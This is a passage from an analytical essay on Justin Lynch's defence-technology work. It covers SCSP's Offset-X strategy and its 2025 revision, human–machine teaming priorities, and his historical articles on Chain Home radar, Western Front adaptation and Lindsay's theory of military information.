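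The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, makes the same point about cyberattacks, arguing that deterring them depends mainly on political resolve. Companies can help detect and attribute an attack, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically.

AI could weaken the later steps too. Leaders may not trust a finding that analysts cannot explain, and an accused government can dismiss the evidence as fabricated. Moving ships works as a warning only if the opponent believes that leaders chose to send them. If software recommends or directs more of these movements, the opponent may find it harder to tell a warning from a routine action or an error. Attribution also does little against an aggressor who acts openly, as China would in an invasion of Taiwan, though early detection would still give Taiwan and its allies time to prepare.

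### People and machines in one team

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, the fullest account of the subject with Lynch's name on it, came out in January 2024, four months after he left SCSP. It is a joint guide by SCSP and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Its six authors, led by Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, drew on three workshops held in London and Washington between November 2022 and February 2023, while Lynch was still at SCSP.

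They distinguished two kinds of partnership. In human–machine collaboration, a computer helps people think, above all when they make decisions. In human–machine teaming, people and machines carry out tasks in the physical world, and each changes what the other does. A howitzer is only a tool by this definition, because it gives its crew no information or behavior of its own that they have to take into account. A drone that recognizes targets is different:

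1. An operator sends the drone into defended airspace under rules of engagement that limit what it may do.
2. The drone classifies the objects it finds without asking the operator about each one.
3. The operator sees a possible air defense launcher among the results and changes the plan, perhaps sending the drone closer.
4. The new order changes what the drone does and sees next, and the cycle continues.

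The six authors chose five priorities that they thought the American and British militaries could field before 2030. All five were meant to help forces operate inside defended regions.

| Priority | What machines would do | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing, analysis and planning | Sort large volumes of data and propose plans | Small headquarters plan faster |
| Low-cost sensing and attack platforms | Scout and attack in large numbers | Commanders risk fewer people and expensive aircraft |
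| Uncrewed resupply | Carry supplies to scattered units | The enemy has fewer large depots to hit |
| Deception | Stage feints and help attack enemy data links | Enemy commanders doubt their own information |
| Predictive maintenance | Forecast breakdowns and repairs | Units keep more equipment working |

The guide is less clear about when to start on the second priority. The near-term list includes it, but the implementation chapter recommends beginning with command and surveillance and leaving lethal, expendable machines to a second phase, because it is harder to win support for them. That order may be politically sensible, but it would delay the machines that are supposed to overwhelm Chinese defenses, and SCSP planned to close the gap in deterrence by 2027.

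The authors held that people remain better at tasks that depend on context, while machines are faster, more precise and better at handling large volumes of data. They wanted people to keep meaningful control over morally important decisions and the amount of autonomy to vary by mission. SCSP's 2022 version of Offset-X had made no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons, beyond insisting that any military use of new technology follow the laws of armed conflict.

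People also have to catch the machines' mistakes, some of which an enemy will cause deliberately. A few stickers on a road sign can make an image-recognition system misread it, though they would not fool a driver. Russian and Ukrainian forces have made small changes to the GPS coordinates in each other's systems so that weapons miss. The authors expected AI to remain vulnerable to tricks that would not deceive a person, and thought that the side that spotted such errors first would win more engagements.

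This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it conflicts with the aim of having a few people control many machines. The guide mentions a DARPA program in which a small infantry team would control up to 250 air and ground vehicles. If each vehicle sent the team one possible target every ten minutes, a single soldier checking them would have 2.4 seconds for each. Experiments have also found that people put too much trust in AI recommendations about whether to kill. The soldier will probably approve almost everything, which would make the human check mostly a formality.

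The authors hoped that a force able to fight with fewer deaths would deter better, since an opponent could no longer count on casualties to drive Western armies out. But they expected a weaker enemy to target the remaining people, perhaps away from the battlefield, as Iraq did when one of its missiles hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991. They also noted that lower risk to soldiers would make commanders willing to try attacks they now rule out. That could impress an opponent, but it could also make a government more willing to start fighting.

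### Can technology still offset China?

According to RUSI's summary of the joint guide, the West will not have "an obvious, persistent technological advantage" in AI, autonomy or computing. The Pentagon had judged in 2020 that China matched or surpassed the United States in some areas, including air defenses and land-based missiles. The guide's expectation is far from the May 2023 report's aim of achieving and maintaining technological superiority over every potential adversary, although Lynch put his name to both.

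The remaining advantage is in organization. Lynch and his co-authors argued in both documents that American forces trust junior leaders and have long experience combining different arms, while China's political system rewards conformity and loyalty. Even if China copied a drone, it would struggle to develop sergeants who find new uses for it. This is the most persuasive part of Offset-X because it does not require the United States to stay ahead in every technology.

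This is still a bet, because the guide admitted that nobody yet knows whether central or local control will work better with AI. The PLA wants to use AI to give senior commanders closer control of units in the field. If AI does let a distant headquarters direct thousands of units well, China's lack of independent junior leaders will matter less.

Cheap machines in large numbers also suit China's strengths. The first two offsets let the United States avoid matching the Soviet Union in numbers of soldiers or tanks. In a contest of mass-produced drones, American factories would have to compete with those of China, the world's leading drone producer and exporter. Offset-X partly addresses this problem with allies, better software and closer work with industry, but none of these replaces the quadcopters lost in a war that destroys a thousand a day.

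Others doubt the larger claims for AI itself. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, saw "a great deal of hype" about how military AI might transform deterrence. Her example was an argument by SCSP chair Schmidt and two co-authors that a rival's progress toward superintelligent AI could open a window for a disarming preventive strike. Most of Offset-X's proposals, such as spare communication links or faster software approval, would be useful even if AI improved only modestly, but the criticism applies better to its promise to restore superiority.

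### The 2025 revision

SCSP revised the strategy in September 2025, two years after Lynch left. Two of his co-authors from 2023, Luke Vannurden and Ylber Bajraktari, were among the eight people who wrote the new version. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) kept distributed operations, human–machine teaming, software and resilience. Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari wrote in its opening letter that events had validated all four.

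The military had adopted these ideas unevenly. The Air Force's fiscal 2025 plans included more than $500 million for dispersed operations. One Army corps had used AI to find and engage targets with about 1 percent of the usual staff, but most American units had nothing similar. Only 82 Pentagon programs had joined a faster route for buying software in the five years to March 2025.

The new paper changed the setting and the goal. It described the United States as already in confrontation with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, a stage between competition and crisis, and opened with a fictional American defeat over Taiwan in 2027. It called supremacy unrealistic for now. It also proposed setting aside at least 1 percent of the defense budget for innovation and creating two commands, one to design future forces and one to fight in the digital domain. It asked the Pentagon to expand its capacity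 to produce drones and munitions quickly and rely less on stockpiles, which partly addresses the problem of Chinese factories.

SCSP's military concept is now based on sensors, AI and autonomy. Lynch and his co-authors had given people and machines complementary jobs, but Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari foresaw a "largely automated warfighting system", in which AI processes what the sensors find and directs swarms of cheap machines. In the body of the report, machines are still partners that should make up for human weaknesses, so SCSP has not settled how much of the decision-making it wants to leave to people.

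The fighting in Ukraine also cast doubt on Lynch and colleagues' original hope, in 2023, that cheap machines would let commanders make frontal attacks that would once have taken too many lives. Lyons and colleagues found that large numbers of drones have often favored the defender, because an attacker can no longer gather forces unseen. That would help Taiwan's defenders against a Chinese landing, but it would also make it harder for American forces to fight their way in to join them.

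## Industry, teaching and his argument about military adaptation, since 2023

Lynch left SCSP in September 2023 and went into industry. In July 2026 Georgetown listed him as deployment lead for an unnamed defense technology company, without giving his start date or explaining what he deploys. RUSI still describes him only by his old SCSP title.

In July 2026 he was also an adjunct professor in Georgetown's Security Studies Program. George Washington University's *Faculty Directory* listed a Justin Lynch in February 2026 as a lecturer on AI and international security. This is almost certainly the same man, because the university also hosts his CV. According to the CV, he became a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council in May 2023, and Georgetown still gave him that title in July 2026. He belongs to the council's Forward Defense practice, and the council describes his subject as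 how technology affects conflict and how militaries can adapt to it.

He therefore wrote his later commentary while working in an industry that profits when the Pentagon buys new technology quickly. But he had already set out his main views between 2019 and 2021, in four articles under his own name, while he worked for the AI commission.

### The 2020 essay on how warfare might change

*Yet Another Article about Information Technology and the Character of War* (Lynch, 2020) opens with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications facing Germany. The line had retractable gun turrets, flood zones and thousands of bunkers, and it did block an invasion route. But the French army, which many considered the best in Europe, had prepared for a repeat of 1918, and in 1940 German forces outpaced it with fast, concentrated armor, bombers and radio. Lynch argued that the French lost because they fought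 well in a way that no longer mattered much.

Lynch distinguished the nature of war, which is always violent, interactive and political, from its character, which changes with technology, law, ethics and much else. When the character changes, an army can lose most of its value even if it is as skilled as before. He thought information technology might cause such a change, but that nobody could predict what it would look like, because the effects of a new technology appear only when two well-developed forces fight each other. Before 1914, European armies knew what modern firepower did to colonial opponents, but they failed to see that it would favor the defense in a war among themselves. Lynch concluded that the United States should try to "create the next character of war" instead of predicting it.

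He suggested four ways in which it might change:

- **Autonomy.** One person could direct many machines, which might in turn direct even more people. Lynch was lukewarm about this, because most of the benefits would add to things the American military already did well, such as logistics and precision strike.
- **Faster adaptation.** Armies would change their weapons through software, so an enemy might fight differently in each battle.
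- **Infrastructure as a weapon.** An attacker would take control of dams, power grids or air traffic systems and use them to coerce a government, without having to defeat its military first.
- **Targeting individuals.** States would find and attack key people, or send each citizen propaganda that nobody else sees. Lynch cited Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm, but gave no evidence that its messages changed anyone's behavior.

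To find out which of these mattered, he wanted programmers to take part in tactical exercises and an opposing force to remove key players without warning. He also wanted wargames in which electrical grids start wildfires and dams flood American towns. Such experiments would expose weaknesses, but if, as he argued, only a war between two strong forces reveals what a technology does, an exercise against fellow Americans will miss much of it.

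His other historical case is the Battle of Valmy in 1792, where a cautious Prussian army withdrew to spare its expensive soldiers and both sides claimed victory. Battles then rarely involved more than 100,000 men, but within a generation, nationalism and mass armies meant they could involve more than 500,000. Lynch acknowledged that technology alone has rarely, if ever, transformed war, and that social change has usually mattered at least as much. Valmy is good evidence that the character of war can change, but because technology had little to do with that change, it is of little help in judging whether computers will cause another.

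### Chain Home: a new technology and the organization to use it

Lynch had already studied a military that did prepare for a new kind of war. *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System* (Lynch, 2019) describes how Britain developed coastal radar in time for the Battle of Britain. The English Channel and the Royal Navy had protected the country for centuries, but bombers could fly over both.

In January 1935 officials asked Robert Watson-Watt, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, whether anyone could build a radio "death ray". His team tested in February whether an aircraft would deflect radio waves, and he reported that a death ray was unlikely to work but that radio could detect aircraft. By June he had demonstrated an early radar that was too limited for practical use, and in September he demonstrated a better one that sent out pulses. The government authorized a coastal system that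 month and in December approved £60,000 for the first five stations. By September 1939 the system had 20 stations along most of the east coast, which could detect aircraft up to 120 miles away and gave roughly 20 minutes' warning.

Lynch drew three lessons from this. The first is that strategy should guide what a military buys. Many leaders of the Royal Air Force (RAF) believed bombers would always get through and could win wars by themselves, so they tended to neglect Fighter Command. But the RAF and political leaders decided they had to defend Britain against air attack. Fighter Command needed advance warning to do this, which radar could provide. Because the government knew which problem it wanted to solve, it could accept radar even though it had asked for a ray gun.

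The second lesson is to build an imperfect system and improve it. The original stations could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, so the RAF added shorter towers that detected them at 500 feet. Operators also had to make complex calculations to locate a target, until engineers developed a display that showed its position on a map. Lynch praised the government's willingness to take risks, but the government took them in stages. The £60,000 for the first stations was 0.6 percent of the roughly £10 million that the whole system cost.

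Lynch's third lesson is that every team like the one that developed radar needs military, bureaucratic and technical expertise, because good ideas rarely get through a bureaucracy on their merits. Hugh Dowding championed radar within the military, made sure that officers worked with engineers, and helped develop tactics for using it. Watson-Watt negotiated with government and industry and helped find funding. Henry Tizard led the committee that worked out technical problems, such as how to guide fighters to their targets.

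Radar would have been of little use without a Fighter Command that could act on a warning within minutes, so the case supports his view that technology and organization have to develop together. It is weaker evidence for the three roles, because Lynch looked at one success, and a failed program might have had an equally good champion, entrepreneur and scientist.

### The Western Front and the speed of software

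In *Accelerating Adaptation on the Western Front and Today* (2021), Lynch wrote about armies that had to change while they were fighting. Despite the stalemate in the trenches, both sides were racing to adapt, and they turned technology that private companies had developed before the war into weapons. The French army carried 3,000 soldiers to the Marne in 600 taxis, and the British used tractor technology to develop the tank. Few fighter aircraft stayed superior for more than six months. The Hindenburg Line, one of the strongest German defensive positions when it was built in 1916, was obsolete by the time the Allies reached it in 1918.

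Lynch expected software to speed up this race. A ship that left the American east coast in 1918 arrived in Europe with the capabilities it had when it sailed, but a ship today can gain new ones on the way by receiving new targeting or communications software.

This is a good argument about speed, but Lynch also wrote that the biggest changes of the First World War came from tanks and aircraft, which are hardware. A hundred quick updates to a targeting program may matter less than one new machine. His explanation of the German defeat had also shifted. In 2019 he blamed the German army for improving its methods without questioning its objectives. In 2021 he emphasized that the Germans had relied less on new technology than the Allies, who had massed tanks. Both may be true, but he did not weigh these causes against others, such as the arrival of American troops, in either article.

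Lynch recommended that the Pentagon develop its own software talent instead of relying mainly on companies. He proposed a "hub and spoke" structure, in which central hubs would train developers, manage their careers and set standards, while small teams in combat units would spot problems and write early versions of programs. How much to centralize would depend on how much harm an error or a delay could cause. Maintenance software for an aircraft carrier can change slowly and has to be right, so a central facility would control it. An infantry unit constantly faces new conditions and has fewer systems that can fail catastrophically, so it could make more of its own changes.

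The rule works well at these two extremes. It is less helpful for air defense, where an enemy may change tactics overnight but a bad update could cause a system to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### Who is to blame for slow adoption?

In a July 2020 review for the Modern War Institute, "Who Is to Blame for the US Military's Technology Problem?", Lynch had asked why the Pentagon was so slow to adopt information technology. He was reviewing *The Kill Chain* by Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. A kill chain is a network that lets a force understand a situation, decide and act. Brose argued that American kill chains were slow and often did not connect, while China and Russia had built their own networks to defeat American forces.

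Lynch compared the Pentagon to what the political theorist Hannah Arendt called "rule by Nobody", a bureaucracy in which no individual answers for the result. General Mark Milley, for example, publicly attacked the Army's slow process for choosing a new pistol but seemed unable to speed it up. Brose blamed the system rather than the people in it. Lynch accepted some of Brose's advice, such as working within the bureaucracy and judging programs by results. But he doubted that much would improve unless someone changed the system or held its leaders to account, especially since Brose admitted that some leaders already had the authority they needed and did not use it.

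Lynch didn't really answer the question in his title. He called the helplessness of powerful leaders damning to the system, the leaders "or both". Chain Home suggests that giving a few capable people responsibility for a specific problem is a partial remedy.

He also objected that Brose confused combat with war. He wrote that if the United States had built Brose's military in the 1990s, it might have beaten Saddam Hussein's army even faster in 2003 and then made the same political mistakes. The objection also limits his own argument, because a military that adapts faster than any other can still fight for an objective it cannot achieve.

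### The 2025 revisit

On December 24, 2025, War on the Rocks interviewed Lynch about the 2020 essay in a piece titled *Shaping the Character of the Future Fight* (Lynch, 2025). Asked what the United States had done since the essay to shape future warfare, he credited it with programs to develop autonomy and AI-enabled decision-making, buy drones at scale and improve software purchasing. But he did not think it was leading the development of new forms of warfare in a way that would give it a clear qualitative edge.

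He called the lack of systematic, in-person observation in Ukraine one of the most significant missed opportunities. Without observers at the front, the Pentagon finds it hard to learn in detail which weapons and tactics work, and the lessons it does collect often take months or years to spread. He understood the wish to avoid risk, but thought it might leave the military a generation behind. He argued that the military needed to become an early adopter and skip generations of development.

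This is a more modest aim than in 2020, when he wanted the United States to create the next character of war and warned that otherwise someone else would. An early adopter takes up what others have already created. Observers would probably help with that, though by Lynch's own reasoning about 1914 they could also mislead. Armies can watch one war closely and still misjudge the next, and a land war in Ukraine differs greatly from a naval and air war over Taiwan.

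Skipping generations is also hard to reconcile with Chain Home. Britain put flawed equipment into service and learned from it, and a military that skips a generation gives up what it would have learned by using it. Watson-Watt dropped his first kind of radar within about three months, but he had built only a demonstration, so little was lost. Skipping is much riskier when units have to go without equipment while they wait for something better, and a company with a newer product to sell has an obvious interest in recommending it.

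### Lindsay's case against a lasting advantage

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy officer, published *Information Technology and Military Power* in 2020, the same year as Lynch's essay. In *Book Review*, Grossman quotes Lindsay's central claim that information technology becomes more complex and more essential to armed forces without "providing any lasting decisive advantage on the battlefield".

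Lindsay argues that the value of information depends on how an organization handles it. That depends on whether the problem is stable and whether the organization follows fixed procedures or lets its people improvise.

| Problem | Response | Lindsay's term | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Fixed procedures | Managed practice | The best performance |
| Changing or unclear | Fixed procedures | Insulated practice | Routines lose touch with reality |
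| Changing or unclear | Improvisation | Adaptive practice | Useful innovations that are hard to copy elsewhere |
| Stable | Improvisation | Problematic practice | Changes do harm as often as good |

In *Roundtable XII-9*, Grauer, Biddle and colleagues (2021) describe how opponents drive each other through these four conditions. When one side's procedures work well, the enemy changes its behavior until those procedures stop working. The first side then improvises. The enemy settles on the methods that have worked best, which makes the problem stable again, and further improvisation starts to do harm. The first side goes back to fixed procedures, and the cycle repeats.

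Fighter Command is Lindsay's example of managed practice. Its task was clear, and it had a central organization to process reports from radar and 1,000 observation posts. Lynch and Lindsay explain the same victory in compatible ways, since Lynch was interested in how Britain got radar so quickly and Lindsay in why the RAF used the information so well.

They are also closer on advantage than Lindsay's claim suggests. Lynch's own history supports Lindsay's point that an advantage may not last. The Allies led in tanks in 1918, and 22 years later German armor overran France. But an advantage doesn't have to last to decide a war. Germany's lasted long enough to defeat France, and Prussia's losses to Napoleon at Jena and Auerstedt led to almost seven years of subjugation. Lindsay's claim is therefore a weak objection to the 2020 essay, which was mostly about avoiding such a defeat, but a stronger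 one to Offset-X, which promised to maintain technological superiority.

Lynch is also not a good example of someone who holds the belief Lindsay attacks, that technology by itself wins wars. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a contributor to the roundtable by Grauer and colleagues, thought few people held that belief in such a pure form. Two other contributors, Stephen Biddle and Myriam Dunn Cavelty, questioned whether Lindsay's four cases do more than illustrate his theory, and the same doubt applies to Lynch's cases.

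Lynch and Lindsay mainly disagree about speed. Lynch treated faster adaptation as an advantage almost without limit, while Lindsay expects constant change to do harm when the problem is stable. Lindsay also warns that "technologies designed to reduce uncertainty become new sources of it". For example, if the software on Lynch's ship changes while it crosses the ocean, the enemy may not know what the ship can do when it arrives, but the commander waiting for it may not know either.
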